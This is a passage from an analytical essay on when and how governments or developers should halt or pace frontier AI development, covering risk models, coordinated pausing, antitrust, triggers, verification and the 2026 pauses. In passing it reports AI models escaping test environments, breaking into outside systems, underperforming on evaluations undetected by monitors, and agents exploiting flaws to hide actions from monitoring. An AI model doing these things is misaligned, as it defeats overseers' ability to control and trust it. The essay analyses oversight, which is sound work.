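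| Release | Misuse by new customers; copying of published weights | Training and internal use |

Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard to explain what a training halt can achieve. Step hazard comes from creating a more capable model, while state hazard comes from the models that already exist. There is no step hazard during a training halt, but state hazard continues to accumulate. If existing models carry a monthly catastrophe risk of 0.2 percent and the rest of development would add 20 percent, a 12-month halt adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk from the existing models. The halt makes the world safer only if work done in the meantime cuts the later risk by more than those 2.4 points.

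A halt on internal use matters more as AI takes over AI research. As a milder alternative, the AI Futures Project proposes that developers do their research with models that are, for example, nine months old. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, without stopping research.

The choice between halting training and halting release also affects what people learn. Researchers can keep studying existing models during a training halt, while a halt on release cuts off evidence from customers. If the danger comes from customers misusing a model, the regulator can halt its release and let the developer keep testing and repairing it.

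### What does a halt cost?

Customers lose services during a halt and wait longer for better ones. In Gan's scenario, under the policy that leaves an 8 percent risk, they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the only aim is to meet the two limits and safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start are enough, and the loss falls to 4.1 percent.

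Delay could also cause deaths. Suppose a safe AI would lower the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. An extra one in 200 people would then die during each year of delay. Leaving aside lost income and future generations, a one-year halt would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than half a percentage point.

False alarms are unavoidable, even if the regulator does everything right. If it halts technologies that it believes are 75 percent likely to be safe, three out of four of them will be safe. Most correct halts will therefore look like mistakes afterwards. If a safe technology stays at level 3 for good instead of reaching 20, society forgoes 17, which is a strong reason to make halts temporary and keep collecting evidence.

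A halt may shift progress to competitors it does not bind, including those abroad. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Suppose the leader's next step has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the same step by a less careful rival has a 15 percent chance. A lasting halt on the leader would then reduce the risk only if the rival had less than a two-in-three chance of taking the step.

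A halt may also lead to a rush afterwards, because chips and data centres keep improving in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power quadruples in a year. If this doubles the speed of research, a developer that resumes after a 12-month halt with its usual share of computing power does in 11 months the research that would have taken 18 months without the halt. The halt delays the final model by only about five months and leaves everyone less time to react at each stage. Gan's policy avoids the rush by keeping the developer to its original pace. After a year's delay, keeping to that pace takes an eighth of the developer's computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety research.

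### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so the risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, and using the AI is worthwhile. If the annual risk is 2 percent, it is as bad as losing 12 percent, and society should shut the AI down immediately.

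In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should keep using it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. How long this takes depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Jones calls the annual risks "completely made up", so the results only show what the decision depends on.

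In another version, society takes the whole risk at once, and growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year if all goes well. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

A society with a γ of 2 should therefore halt unless it is at least 95 percent sure that AI is safe, or 71 percent sure if AI would halve the death rate. Even unlimited consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because a rich person gains little from becoming richer. A longer life does not lose its value in the same way. Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, though he notes that this may be the best choice.

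Jones compares a risky AI with a world that is safe without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that halting technological progress can be dangerous too. In their basic model, the risk per year depends on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If society takes ten years to pass through a level with a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10 percent. At half the speed, it is about 18 percent, and if society stays at that level forever, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

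*Existential Risk and Growth* argues that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise and later fall as technology advances. Its 2025 version concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result weakens the case for stopping all technological progress much more than the case for halting frontier AI, because it assumes that all technologies speed up together. They accept that holding back tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may reduce risk by more than speeding up or slowing down everything. In one of their examples, protective measures improve with time, however fast the rest of technology advances. Speeding up the dangerous part can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

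Their result also changes if the danger comes from taking new steps. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, delaying it does not reduce that risk, and only cancelling it avoids the risk. A temporary halt on frontier AI would then help only if people used the time to make the next experiment safer.

### Who wants a halt, and when?

Some people want a halt now. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, proposed a treaty that would limit training runs and the computing power outside monitored facilities. If the risk is 75 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's example, society's belief in safety is 25 percent, too low for even the first step in the earlier examples. Waiting for a clear warning would also be irresponsible if a model could escape human control during training or hide its capabilities. An unnecessary halt would be a less serious mistake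 than allowing extinction, because a government could reverse only the halt.

In the model, a developer that shared society's belief about the danger would also stop, unless competition kept it going. An immediate compulsory halt is therefore useful mainly if developers are far more optimistic than society or would lose too much by stopping alone. Both conditions are plausible, but the treaty would have to bind the developers' rivals too.

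Others would halt development only when a defined trigger is met. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit on the catastrophic risk each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2026 for slowing down to gain a year or two for safety research and testing, although slowing down is not the same as halting. A trigger lets developers with good evidence of safety continue and gives the rest a reason to prepare safeguards in advance. It is also closest to the halting test, because it responds to evidence. But if assessors disagreed as widely as the forecasters Koh and Sanguanmoo cite, one might put a company's monthly risk at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent. Triggers based on what a model has demonstrably done would be easier to apply but might come too late.

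In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build the capacity to regulate but avoid heavy restrictions for now. They argue that recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will start too late. They would spend almost without limit on this preparation, because even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. They are wary of detailed rules because governments predict technology badly. For example, a 1992 US law on home taping became mostly obsolete almost immediately, when personal computers spread.

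Their approach fits the finding that a regulator's evidence determines how well a halt works. It also allows for later halts, since they accept that a substantive response may become necessary if serious dangers appear. But if a model becomes dangerous before the legislature has granted the power to halt it, even a well-informed regulator could do little more than ask the developer to stop.

One argument against any halt power is that strict regulation can itself do harm. Winter and Bullock, who reject a fully hands-off approach, acknowledge that strict rules on nuclear energy may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people continued to breathe polluted air. Officials also have reason to halt too often, since voters blame them for disasters they allowed but rarely for cures they delayed. If democracies halt while authoritarian states continue, worse governments may end up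 controlling the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that slower growth may prolong a dangerous period.

Winter and Bullock answer that nobody would leave the ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and that truly transformative AI could matter as much to national security. Opponents of a halt power can reply that most AI models are nothing like nuclear weapons. That is a good argument for a narrow power, but it doesn't show that a government should have no power to stop a model that is comparably dangerous.

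### Which facts divide them?

Much of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is. Under Jones's cut-offs, development is allowed at a risk of 0.1 percent and forbidden at 75 percent for every value of γ in the table. More evidence about particular models could narrow the disagreement, but some of the dispute is about models that don't exist yet.

People also disagree about whether waiting makes AI safer. Those who expect safety research to work quickly have reason to support a short halt, while those who expect it to achieve little may want no halt or a very long one. Measuring how much a given amount of research reduces dangerous behaviour would help settle this disagreement, though results from today's models may not carry over to stronger ones.

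How rivals would respond is also uncertain. If they would stop too, or are many years behind, a halt adds little risk. If they are six months behind and would continue, a long halt could let a less careful developer take the lead. Advocates of an immediate halt tend to propose a treaty to prevent this, while opponents doubt that it would hold.

Finally, a halt on defined triggers works only if the warning arrives early enough and outsiders can confirm it. The Astra findings are encouraging because the developer found a dangerous capability before release and others could have repeated the attacks. But nobody noticed the Medicare breach for 54 days.

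Koh and Sanguanmoo take no position on whether a halt is warranted yet. They wrote in June 2026 that society may still be some distance from needing any policy action, and that governments may fail to act even when it is needed. Incidents made public later that year showed that models could break into outside systems without permission, but none caused enough harm to justify a general halt. Halting one model or one activity requires much less evidence about AI as a whole, because the regulator only has to judge the next step.

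## How would a halt be triggered, checked and lifted?

A regulator with the power to halt a model also needs to know when to use that power, how to check whether the developer has stopped, and when to let the developer start again. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

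### Coordinated pausing

Felstead considers a scheme from 2023 the most developed proposal for a pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that all frontier developers should stop certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
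3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, possibly with outside help.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use and publish no related research. They would have to avoid releasing the weights of frontier models in the first place. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar.

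The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply.

| Version | What binds developers | Who monitors them | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together | High |
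| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | In between |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that doesn't pause could cause severe harm. They think a mutual auditor is the best compromise between what society needs and what developers might accept. They also think the law should eventually require evaluations and pauses. They admit that no empirical evidence yet supports the scheme's benefits.

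Stopping all developers at once could make a developer more willing to report a failed test. In the earlier example, where a delay cost $500 million and the chance of detection was one in five, the fine had to be $2.5 billion. If $300 million of that loss came from customers switching to rivals, and the rivals had to stop too, reporting would cost $200 million and a fine of $1 billion would be enough. Developers would also gain from sharing safety research, since a competitor's failed test would stop their own work.

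But developers could abuse the same rule. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that one that is behind might want a pause to catch up. They suggest transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. *Response to “Coordinated pausing”*, a post on LessWrong, objects that developers worried about falling behind would need clearer reasons to accept the drawbacks of pausing.

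### Can competitors agree to stop?

US antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but if competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. According to Felstead, a contract to stop developing and releasing models could count as an agreement to limit output.

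Even a court willing to weigh the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the US Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause on frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company that lost would owe three times the damages, so a $200 million loss to customers would cost it $600 million. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not.

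Commitments, duties to notify competitors and penalties for leaving make a pause effective, but they also make it legally risky because they are evidence of an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers commit separately and pass warnings through an auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. A law that ordered developers to stop would largely remove the legal risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

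Since 2023, developers have moved closer to the idea but have not committed to it. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a shared mechanism to slow or stop development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Felstead reports that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. US antitrust authorities have also opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could eventually clarify when a pause is lawful.

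### What does a trigger need?

A trigger needs something to measure, a threshold, someone who decides whether a model has crossed it, a right of appeal, and a condition for resuming.

The threshold is harder to set when one failure stops every developer. Suppose five developers each submit a safe model to an evaluation that wrongly fails one safe model in ten. The chance that a false alarm stops all five is 41 percent. If a halt required the same model to fail two independent tests, the chance would fall to 5 percent. But if each test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, requiring two failures would catch only 64 percent. A regulator could order a brief stop after the first failure and a longer one after the second. This would limit the disruption from false alarms, though some dangerous models would still get through.

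Whoever decides will need some discretion, because a score can't capture everything that matters. That discretion is also why developers need a right of appeal to someone else. In Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement, an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes. If going further would be irreversible, the halt should stay in place during the appeal, so the appeal has to be quick. If a halt costs $10 million a day, a two-week appeal costs a wrongly accused developer $140 million, and a six-month appeal about $1.8 billion.

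Alaga and Schuett suggest that resuming after a pause should require passing harder and more varied evaluations than avoiding one. One reason is that developers can retake tests. A dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing each time has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The regulator should therefore count every attempt and ask the developer to explain what it changed between attempts.

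It also matters whether a halt ends or continues if nobody acts. A halt that expires unless the regulator renews it protects developers from a slow or hostile regulator, but it requires the regulator to prove that the danger remains. A halt that lasts until the developer shows that its safeguards work puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has better information. The second kind seems better for a model that has failed a test twice, provided the developer knows in advance what it has to show.

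### Which measure of development works best?

A regulator can know a model's training compute, the number of operations used to train it, before training starts. But training compute is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, and the amount needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. If it halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, far below California's threshold. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal from June 2026 that would start with compute thresholds, review them at least once a year and eventually replace them with capability thresholds.

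Capability scores are closer to what matters, but they can be unreliable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Felstead cites METR's finding that horizons double roughly every four months, so a fourfold difference between two methods amounts to eight months of progress. If a halt applied at 40 hours, and one method gave 20 hours and another gave 80, the model would be either four months short of the threshold or four months past it.

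AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and suggests including private tests that companies cannot train for. A company might still make its model underperform to avoid a limit. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and searching the company's research for attempts to teach it to underperform. Monitoring alone would be weaker protection, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it.

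A failed evaluation is the most direct sign of danger, but it comes only after at least some training. Developers may also train models to pass. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping test questions private and using long evaluations that involve people. They also warn that bringing out a dangerous ability to measure it can be dangerous, much like research that makes a virus more infectious. The tested model must also be the one the developer uses. The version of GPT-4 that auditors examined differed from the one OpenAI released.

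Some proposals focus on AI's share of AI research, because a model that does most of the work of building its successor could speed up development beyond human control. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR finding from November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A regulator can learn more from a speed-up like this than from AI's share of tasks. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, but no faster if AI did 90 percent of the work at human speed.

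No single measure is good enough to trigger a long halt. Compute could determine which training runs need scrutiny, and a capability score or a sudden speed-up could prompt tests partway through training. A failed evaluation that others can repeat would then justify a halt. This process would still miss dangers that nobody has learned to test for.

### How could outsiders verify a halt?

Independent evaluators working inside the company could check a halt. AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same kind of access as trusted employees, so that they can compare the company's claims with what its chips are doing. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators in after a call by Anthropic's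 Dario Amodei in September.

Inside access can reveal gaps in the company's own records. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An auditor who relied only on the logs would have missed any actions hidden this way.

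Records of computing power provide a separate check, though they are much more useful for confirming that a large training run has stopped than for catching small improvements. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for 29 days. If the company secretly used only 5 percent of its chips, the same run would take 19 months, so even rough records could expose it. But a smaller run of 10^24 operations, perhaps to improve an existing model, would take that 5 percent less than six days.

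Partial limits are harder to verify than a complete stop. Under one of AI Futures Project's proposals, 70 percent of a company's computing power would serve outside customers, 25 percent would go to safety research, and 5 percent would go to making models more capable. If the company moved 2,000 of its 100,000 chips from customers to capability research, the customers' share would fall only from 70 to 68 percent, but capability research would gain 40 percent more computing power. Auditors would have to measure the larger shares very accurately to detect such a shift.

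Even a complete halt has loopholes. AI Futures Project's simplest option is to require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A company could still generate training data before the halt, and its staff could find more efficient ways to run models during it. To prevent companies from continuing their research through customers, AI Futures Project would forbid them to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

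Companies that rent out computing power could also help enforce a halt. Alaga and Schuett suggest that these companies write pauses into their terms of service and refuse access to developers that break those terms. The companies could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed models' weights. This would reveal any later change to the weights, but not whether the change made the model more dangerous. Developers that own their data centres would need other auditors.

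### What can existing law stop?

In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a panel of scientists can also alert it to a danger. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine.

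These powers are much weaker before release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 93 does not mention an order to stop training. The Commission could therefore withdraw a dangerous model from European customers, but it may not have the power to stop a company in California from training a model or letting its own staff use it.

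No US statute clearly allows the government to halt development because a model is dangerous, and California's SB 53 does not authorise the state to stop training. In June 2026, Felstead called for Congress to require developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, but saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

AI Futures Project is more confident, and thinks the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. It mentions the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, as one possible way to control the supply of computing power. But it accepts that some of its proposals, including an agency that could compel audits, may need approval from Congress. A president who relied on emergency powers would probably face a court challenge, and the developer might continue its work in the meantime.

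Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might act against a developer if the public learned that its model had failed a dangerous-capability test. This seems more promising for a model on sale than for one with no consumers yet.

### The pauses of 2026

Without such laws, developers decided for themselves when to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work or held back a model at least five times between August and November 2026.

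| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Part of its training for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | It followed break-ins by Anthropic's models | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
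| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of frontier models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns | The planned release | OpenAI scrapped it and later unveiled another Astra model |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its safety standards | Large-scale training of its next model | Still in force in early December |

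OpenAI's August pause came soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for models OpenAI meant to deploy. Despite the extra safeguards, a model later reached the internet, and OpenAI paused again 23 days after restarting its largest run.

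The September pause had the clearest condition for resuming. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training. It concluded that agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This conclusion does not rule out that a more determined agent could find one.

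OpenAI chose the test, ran it and decided that it had passed. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, three weeks after training resumed. An outside body with the power to lift the pause could have insisted on checking the fixes before training resumed.

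A developer can give up a release even though no law requires it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Stopping the release protected customers, but did not by itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally or building on it.

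Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. No particular incident prompted its November delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

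The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, while smaller internal research continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic also promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In October it agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, which could allow an independent check, but Anthropic itself decides whether the work is good enough.

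A company can also rewrite its own trigger. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads last only a few months, so this condition may often let the company continue. A weaker pledge doesn't always make a company less cautious, since Anthropic still delayed its next model in November, but it means competitors and the public can't rely on the company to stop next time.

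These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept real delays. They are much weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a legal order, because each company chose when to stop and was free to resume at any time.

### Could the pacing proposals work as speed limits?

Several 2026 proposals would slow frontier development without stopping it. To work like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, they need a measure of progress that outsiders can check and someone with the authority to change the limit as evidence arrives.

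In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards among developers in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian states where possible. None of these steps sets a limit on how fast models may improve, though they could supply evidence for one.

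In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). UNN notes that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research can continue with the previous model. Suppose the next model takes 120 days of research with the newest model, and research with the previous one goes three quarters as fast. A 14-day wait then delays the next model by three and a half days, and a 90-day wait by about three weeks. If research with the previous model is only half as fast, the delays are seven days and 45 days. The wait slows development more when each new model speeds up research more, which is when a speed limit matters most. But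 14 days is too short to make much difference, and the wait doesn't depend on what evaluators find.

Amodei also wants legislation that, according to UA.News, would require developers to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. The assessments would come early enough to prevent internal accidents, but the power to ban would come too late unless it also covered training and internal use. Amodei considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's best standards are far too low, and objects that the company is still racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

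AI Futures Project offers more precise rules. Its options include the temporary pause, the division of computing power, the nine-month rule for models used in AI research and the monthly cap on risk. It would start with the simplest measures and move to better ones as the government learned how to enforce them.

Its fixed shares of computing power treat every company alike, so a government would find it difficult to use them against a company it dislikes. However, they limit the inputs to research rather than the danger of its results. AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would improve capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent of computing power to capability research, so the real limit would be nearer 10 percent than 5. To discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety work, it would make them publish the results and most of the code. It also accepts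 that fixed shares delay development mostly while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is least valuable. The rule about older models slows development more at higher capability levels.

A cap on risk most closely resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, because it can loosen when safeguards improve and tighten when new dangers appear. But it depends on assessors whom companies will try to influence, and the suggested limit of about 1 percent a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. AI Futures Project chose the figure because it thinks the United States, acting alone, could not go much slower without losing its lead to China. With an international agreement, it would aim for much longer delays. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to put off superintelligence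 until 2040.

The group is divided on whether to slow development aggressively now, but its members agree on trying out moderate limits immediately, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research. This would give auditors practice before anyone depended on them to enforce a stricter limit.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in November that there should be evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such a cap would need a reliable way to measure systems that are more capable than the people testing them. Current capability scores are already hard to interpret, so the idea is not yet ready to enforce.

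The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to IFP, a US think tank. The letter doesn't set a cap or trigger a halt, but the verification methods it calls for would be useful to a regulator whatever limit the regulator later chose.

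Political agreement may be harder to reach than technical agreement. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them. Governments could start that work before agreeing on a limit, and without it neither side could tell whether the other had slowed down.
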